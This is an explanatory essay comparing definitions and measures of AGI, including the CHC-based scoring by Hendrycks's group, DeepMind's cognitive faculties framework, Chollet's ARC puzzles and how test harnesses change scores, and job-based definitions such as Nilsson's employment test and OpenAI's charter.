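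The result has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and the top layer is g, the general factor. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in one standard version, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, and explains that Hendrycks's group left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest.

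"A Definition of AGI" informally defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking. It scores systems on ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
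| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could retain new information from one day to the next. Typical questions concern the name of someone the system met yesterday or the user's grocery list. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 did not earn the point for adaptation, which involves a card-sorting test where the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from feedback on which guesses are right.

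Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of tasks with examples instead of a fixed set of questions, partly because developers can train their models on a fixed set. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. But two graders may reach different totals, and the group names no official judge, saying only that readers can decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

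The group wanted to stop AGI from being a "constantly moving goalpost". The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else. McGrew is also an author, so the group probably didn't misunderstand the CHC model, but his involvement doesn't show that the model fits machines.

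In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there were no official scores to measure the progress of newer models.

### Averages and weights

A system that scores 90 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, long-term memory storage, averages 81 per cent. That sounds close to AGI, but the system cannot remember anything it learned yesterday. Hendrycks's group describes a similar system with a total of 90 per cent and "amnesia", and recommends publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

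In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, proposes a different remedy. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but he thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the mean zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily.

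Here is what happens to the imaginary system as its memory improves and its other nine scores stay at 90 per cent:

| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The ordinary average barely changes when a system goes from having no memory to having a little. The geometric mean changes too much, jumping from 0 to 57 per cent when the system gains a single percentage point in one domain. A small error in measuring the weakest ability could therefore greatly change the result.

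Fourati's compromise uses a formula that includes all three averages as special cases:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 the harmonic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages them. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24, compared with 27 and 58 for their ordinary averages. (The total of 58 for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks's group now gives.)

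Fourati has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number because the formula breaks down at zero. The final score therefore depends partly on a number that Fourati chose for computational convenience. The reported geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 per cent, but it would be zero with a true zero for memory, and about 39 per cent if Fourati had replaced that zero with 1 per cent.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-5's 24 per cent on the measure is closer to those scores than its ordinary average is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities are different quantities and can be close by coincidence.

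Under each of these averages, a system scores 100 per cent overall if and only if it scores 100 per cent in every domain, so the choice of average does not affect when a system counts as AGI under this definition. It affects only statements about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there.

The same is true of the weights, as long as every domain has one. Hendrycks's group weighted the domains equally to prioritise breadth, and acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. Oddly, planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which an evaluator can test by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. The score also depends on the list of domains. In McGrew's list, storing and retrieving long-term memories is one ability, but the definition splits it into two. If it were a single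 domain and the resulting nine domains were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score about 61 per cent instead of 57.

Leaving out an ability changes what counts as AGI. Hendrycks's group does not count motor skills, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also takes its domains from the CHC model, gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A program that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50 per cent on that scale. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), psychologists developed the CHC model independently of any verdict about AI, but adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying the result are all discretionary.

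### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They argued that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks's group, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They wanted to replace subjective claims about AGI with measurements that researchers and policymakers could use.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

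Evaluation has three stages. First, researchers test a system on many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that the answers can't appear in its training data. An independent party should check the tasks and results, a sensible precaution when the framework comes from a company that builds the systems. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty and report the ten results as a profile.

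DeepMind's new framework says that AI systems should be compared with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Its 2023 standard compared them with skilled adults. The new framework counts knowledge of the law, for example, as part of memory. Most people in such a sample know little law, so a system could know more than nearly all of them and still know less than an ordinary lawyer.

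Burnell and colleagues describe some possible profiles but do not name a score at which a system becomes AGI. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the people sampled in each, and would probably do well in many real situations. This profile is close to what Legg elsewhere calls "minimal AGI". A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

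Even the middle profile, which requires above-median scores in all ten faculties, is more demanding than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well below half unless the correlations are almost perfect. A typical person would therefore fail this test, and would also fall short of the 100 per cent standard in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper says that this standard means mastery of everything tested, not merely having a college degree.

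The two groups also disagree about tools. DeepMind's researchers would normally test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent, and that internet access would turn a test of memory into a test of searching. Hendrycks's group calls such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. In its view, neither a search engine nor a long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) is a substitute for long-term memory. A model that looks up its notes from yesterday might therefore do well under DeepMind's framework but poorly under Hendrycks's.

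### A contest for the missing tests

The DeepMind paper gives no scores for real systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Researchers had plenty of benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but lacked tests of other abilities. To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes. In the blog post that launched it, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) asked for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The best two entries for each ability would win $10,000 each, and the best four overall would win $25,000 each.

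The results came out on 1 June. One grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site for users of no-code software. The piece also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another grand prize winner was "blatant AI slop", but it offers no evidence beyond the forum's reaction, so the accusation may be unfounded.

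Turn Bench, a winner in the executive functions category, consists of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of Turn Bench's two creators, describes how the model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this was a critical mistake, and then continued because "I must finish what I started". Five human testers found the other set of games, simulated battles, quite trivial. That is enough people to show that a game is not too hard for humans, but DeepMind's protocol requires a representative baseline, which would take far more.

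Another entry in the same category tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. An ordinary optimisation program can compute the best schedule, which makes grading easy, but a model with access to that program could avoid doing the planning itself, a problem that also arises with memory and search.

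Google DeepMind followed up in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a further $50,000 was on offer to people who could find more tasks that leading models get wrong.

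### Whether machines have the same abilities

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. It would miss an ability that all healthy adults had to the same degree, because that ability would produce no correlations. Designers of intelligence tests also have little reason to include questions that everyone gets right. A machine might therefore lack such an ability and still do well on tests made for people. Answering the same easy question correctly on ten occasions may be one example, so it is worth testing separately.

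People's abilities are correlated, so a few short tasks reveal quite a lot about a person. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. When abilities are this uneven, success on one task is a less reliable guide to performance on another.

Many abilities also correlate in AI models. Hendrycks's group cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. This could just mean that bigger models are better at most things, and it does not show that their abilities fall into the same groups as people's. To test whether they do, researchers would have to give the same tests to a large and varied set of models, not just two from one company, and run a new factor analysis.

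Fourati's case for penalising uneven profiles has a related weakness. It relies on evidence that human abilities depend on one another, for instance that poor working memory limits reasoning. This dependence may be much weaker in machines, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with only 4 points out of 10 for working memory. A better argument for the penalty, which doesn't rely on psychology, is that an assistant that forgets everything overnight would struggle with a job that takes weeks.

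DeepMind's taxonomy relies less on correlations, since it also draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Its researchers still expect that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. They have already had to add "text perception" as a separate sense, because a language model receives text directly as data, while people take it in by sight, sound or touch. They also don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores because, they say, these mechanisms are specific to humans and may not matter for AI. Hendrycks's group bases 30 of its 100 points on that distinction.

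Employers and schools use human ability tests because decades of research connect the scores with how well people do at work and in school. Turn Bench points out that little comparable research exists for language models, and does not claim that a model that wins the farm game will manage a real project well. Burnell and colleagues have good theoretical reasons to expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

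## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks

The Google DeepMind and Center for AI Safety frameworks score what a system can do when tested, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that such scores do not measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

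Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building knowledge of the task into it, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good action, and handles any new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data, it would play the game superbly but could do nothing else.

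His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that practised the video game *Dota 2* for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. The program also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Mitchell's doubt about machines that pass the bar exam also applies to chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used a more general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers, in which case, Chollet says, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

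### The measure

Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the skills are valuable and the tasks require adaptation. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on a task, and value is how much the evaluator cares about the system reaching that level. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long.

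- **Priors** are the share of that program that the system already has before training. If its starting state supplies 20 of the 100 bits, its priors are 0.2. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training gives the system, leaving out anything it has already absorbed. A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more experience than a fast one.
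- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing once you have both the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works in the test.

If two learners both start with priors of 0.2 and face the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the one that needs 0.3 of experience to solve it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1, and the one that needs 0.8 scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. This calculation leaves out value and skill. A program that contains the full solution from the start scores zero, because nothing is left to generalise.

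Generalisation difficulty also limits the usefulness of Occam's razor, on which Legg and Hutter relied. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees the number −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simple rule that positive numbers are true fits both. If the learner is then tested on −0.1 and the right answer is "true", the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

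Like universal intelligence, this measure cannot be calculated exactly and depends on how much each task counts, which Chollet calls entirely subjective. He does not present his definition as the one true one, and he thinks it is a mistake to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense. Like LeCun, he regards human minds as specialised. For instance, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest. He therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks.

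The formula includes information but not computing power, time or energy. Chollet mentions the last three as possible additions, and the cost of computing later became a large part of the argument about his test.

### The ARC puzzles

Because Chollet could not calculate the formula, he built a test that holds some of its terms roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, originally had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle gives about three example pairs of input and output grids, with squares in up to ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every square correct.

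The small number of examples limits experience, and the private puzzles have rules that developers have not seen. To control for priors, Chollet uses only concepts that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of familiar things.

In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a version reduced to a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

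| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · R | · B R · · |
| Test | R R · · B | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three squares to the right", but the second doesn't, because red moves two squares to the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the test, the solver must also treat the two adjacent red squares as one object, so the answer is · · R R B. The rule is obvious to a person, but a program has to find it among a vast number of possible rules.

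ARC has had three versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, announced the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026.

| Version | What the test-taker does | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | Two people solved 97% and 98% of the private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with puzzles designed to resist brute-force search | At least two members of the public solved each task |
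| ARC-AGI-3 | Plays unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal | About 500 members of the public set a standard for the number of moves |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task in version 2. At least one of them solved each task, but this does not mean that a typical person would solve them all.

In version 3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100 per cent only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. This scoring method is closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier versions, because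 each action is a unit of experience.

But the score does not account for a system's prior knowledge. In 2019, Chollet wrote that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. Large language models clearly do not meet this condition, because they have learned from a large part of the internet. A high score from one of them shows that it can adapt to a new puzzle after a few examples or moves. It does not show that the model is intelligent by the 2019 formula, which would also divide by everything relevant the model knew beforehand.

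### Prize money and the methods it attracted

Chollet's paper defined intelligence and also recommended a research method. He described ARC as a problem in program synthesis, where a computer searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. At the time, he thought no existing machine-learning technique could handle the puzzles.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, started a public contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The 2025 edition set aside $700,000 of this for a grand prize, according to ARC Prize, with smaller sums for papers and top scores. Winners must publish their methods. The contest also limits computing power to $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, so contestants cannot simply rent more machines.

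Many entrants searched for programs. Some of the 2025 paper awards went to work on evolutionary search, in which a system repeatedly alters its best candidate programs and keeps the improvements. Case and Danger later built a search program with no neural network, which they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The program solved 13 per cent of the public version 2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each.

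Others let a neural network continue training during the test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the example grids, including those of the puzzles it was about to solve. He was already interested in how to learn from few examples, and chose ARC because the test was small and cheap to work on.

The most famous result came from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on hidden version 1 puzzles, compared with about 5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The run cost roughly $20 a puzzle. A second run scored 87.5 per cent but used 172 times as much computing power, or more than $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate. These costs were estimates because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model, and ARC Prize later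 raised its estimate about tenfold.

Chollet accepted o3 as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. His original formula ignores computing power, so o3's cost did not count against it, but ARC Prize now plots scores against cost per task and treats low cost as part of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

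Chollet also followed his own recommendation in January 2025, when he and Knoop announced Ndea, a company that plans to build AGI by using neural networks to guide program search. This gives him a commercial interest in the kind of method his definition favours. He has criticised the industry's concentration on large language models, saying that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

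*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered the contest that year and that paper submissions rose from 90 in 2024 to 708. Four teams passed 85 per cent on version 2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

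These figures are good evidence that a definition drew thousands of people to a particular problem once it had a test and prize money attached. Its influence on the largest laboratories is harder to establish. They report ARC scores when they launch models, but OpenAI would very probably have developed long reasoning anyway, because it also helps with mathematics and programming.

### How test software changes a score

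Language models scored very poorly on version 3 at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July the best score on the hidden games was only 7.8 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI suspected the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, sends back the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

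Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, below the "human" mark of 100. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

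On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
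|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 per cent, takes the best result from each column, and these come from different levels of effort. The gap is 36 points at the maximum level and 45 at the high level. Extra reasoning made little difference with the adapter but usually helped a great deal with the standard harness, probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct the game every time.

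The adapter only let the model keep what it had already worked out, and human players also remember their plans from one move to the next, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which has the advantage of treating all companies alike. The 62.7 figure is better for comparing models under identical conditions, while 99.9 better reflects what the model can do as customers use it. ARC Prize now publishes both.

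In a more elaborate harness from Zeng and colleagues, models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked its predictions against what happened and used it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99 per cent on the public games in July, before Astra existed. The team ran Opus first, used Fable to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which slightly inflates the total.

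With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. People were still much cheaper. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

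By December, according to Faisal, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent without. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, so the choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead.

### The leaderboard objection

When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It did not call Astra AGI, although OpenAI's president did. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that ability. Their rules never change at random and their goals are fixed, unlike most of what people deal with. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but thought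 the key question was how robust this ability would be elsewhere.

Some critics doubt that ARC measures general intelligence even in principle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that it measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. In 2019, before his own test became an online contest, Chollet warned that people who optimise for a single metric take shortcuts on everything the metric doesn't measure, and that the models that win online contests are often too specialised to use on the real problem.

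The winning methods partly support this objection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 per cent on version 2 and 76 per cent on version 3 on the public leaderboards. Much of the work went into compressing a large language model to fit the permitted hardware and making it run faster, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to any one idea. This is useful engineering, but we learn little from it about the nature of intelligence. However, the system did not train on the test games. It learned their rules as it played, keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, which is the kind of learning Chollet wanted to encourage.

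The organisers reply that they replace each test as AI systems master it. Version 4, which they hope to launch in early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Replacing tests stops a solved one from directing research indefinitely, and hidden puzzles make answers harder to memorise, but neither shows that any version predicts success outside the puzzles. In his 2019 guidelines, Chollet asked for that evidence in the form of a statistical relationship between test scores and performance on real tasks. The organisers point instead to the year's mathematical breakthroughs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they think drew on the same abilities as the games. Those results are encouraging, but a few breakthroughs in mathematics do not replace scores on a broad sample of ordinary work.

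Replacing the tests also means that no single score can establish AGI. After the o3 result, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the organisers would respond to a perfect score on version 4 by designing version 5, and only their repeated failure to find such tasks would indicate AGI.

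## Definitions based on paid work

Paid jobs include a large number of tasks that nobody designed to test machines. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" based on these jobs. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his measure of progress, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

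Nilsson drew his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, shows 22 of them, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Because some of the jobs involve physical work, a program without a body could not get close to full marks. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

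*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that Nilsson later relaxed the test by asking whether we *could* automate a job, regardless of whether anyone had. He did so partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested running the test with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Mitchell's objection to the bar exam applies here too, and Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, likewise warns that tests made for people can mislead when a machine takes them.

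The employment test also measures only the fraction of jobs done, so 1,500 narrow programs could pass it together. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted his statement as a "pragmatic" goal for AGI research in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a detailed measure of it.

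### The wording of OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, it depends on whether machines can replace people.

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent a draft of the charter to Elon Musk, who had recently left OpenAI's board, and asked for his thoughts. The draft, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, has "economically-valuable creative work". Musk replied 51 minutes later that it sounded fine. The published charter drops "creative", and neither man explains in his email why the word was included or removed. A system that did all the world's driving and bookkeeping but could not design anything might meet the published definition, but would probably have failed the draft one.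 In the charter, OpenAI credits feedback from many people inside and outside the organization, without specifying who suggested what.

Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the charter to Congress the same month it was published, in testimony that also covered the workforce and measuring AI (Clark, 2018).

OpenAI's wording has changed over time. In March 2019, on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure for raising capital, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* used "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". This is a weaker requirement, since a dishwasher, for example, is automated but not highly autonomous. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

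### What the sentence requires

"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a system that needs constant help. If a lawyer breaks a case into steps, feeds each one to a model and checks every citation, the model is a capable tool but not a very autonomous one. The charter does not specify how much supervision is too much. It is also unclear whether a system qualifies if it could work alone but its customers insist on approving every decision. Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by putting autonomy on a separate scale from ability.

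"Outperform" means that AI must do better than humans, whereas Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) observes that company definitions like these do not specify which humans they mean. They also leave out cost. If a machine's translations are slightly worse than a professional's but cost a thousandth as much, many buyers will prefer the machine, and it is debatable whether it has outperformed the translator.

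"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether that is half of all jobs or half of the tasks that make up those jobs. If ten jobs each consist of ten tasks, a system that can do nine of the tasks in every job can do 90 per cent of the tasks but cannot do any of the jobs in full.

"Economically valuable" suggests counting money, and the result can then differ from a count of tasks. Here is an imaginary economy with ten tasks, in which employers pay $100 billion a year in wages:

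| Task | Wages ($ billion) | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 5 | Yes |
| Scheduling | 5 | Yes |
| Proofreading | 4 | Yes |
| Translation | 6 | Yes |
| Routine customer queries | 6 | Yes |
| Transcription | 4 | Yes |
| Nursing | 20 | No |
| Building | 18 | No |
| Teaching | 17 | No |
| Management | 15 | No |

The system does six of the ten tasks, so it meets a definition based on the number of tasks. It doesn't meet one based on their economic value, because those six tasks account for only $30 billion of the wages.

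Another defect of counting tasks is that the result depends on how the work is divided. If a statistician splits nursing into four tasks, the list grows to thirteen and the system does 46 per cent of them. It now fails, although it does the same work as before and that work still accounts for 30 per cent of wages.

Wages have a different weakness as a measure, because automation can change them. Suppose employers adopt the system and the wages they pay for its six tasks fall by half, to $15 billion. Total wages are then $85 billion and the system's share is 18 per cent. Its commercial success has moved it further from AGI by this measure. An evaluator could prevent this by using the wages of a fixed year, but the list of tasks would become outdated. In 1800 most American workers were in farming, so a list from that year would give enormous weight to ploughing and reaping.

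### Ability and adoption

The charter defines AGI by what a system can do, while "transformative AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularised in 2016, is defined by its effects. It means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require generality, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify. An economist could confirm such a change from growth figures, though probably only once it was well under way.

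Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines "transformative AI" by a test closer to Nilsson's. In the "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The system in the table, at 30 per cent, would not qualify.

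Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks that take days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at once, each working faster than a human. This is a much higher standard than "outperform humans" if the comparison is with ordinary workers, but it includes no requirement about wages or a share of jobs. It also doesn't require the model to have a body, although the model could operate robots and laboratory equipment by computer. A system could therefore meet the definition while people still did most nursing and construction work.

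An AI's economic effect can lag behind its ability by years. If an AI learns to prepare accounts as well as an accountant, firms still have to buy it, connect it to their records and decide who is liable for mistakes, and they may also have to reorganise the work around it. The economic historian Paul David documented a similar delay with electricity. Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls the gap in AI today "capability overhang", and reports that the company's typical power user draws on seven times as much computing power as its typical user.

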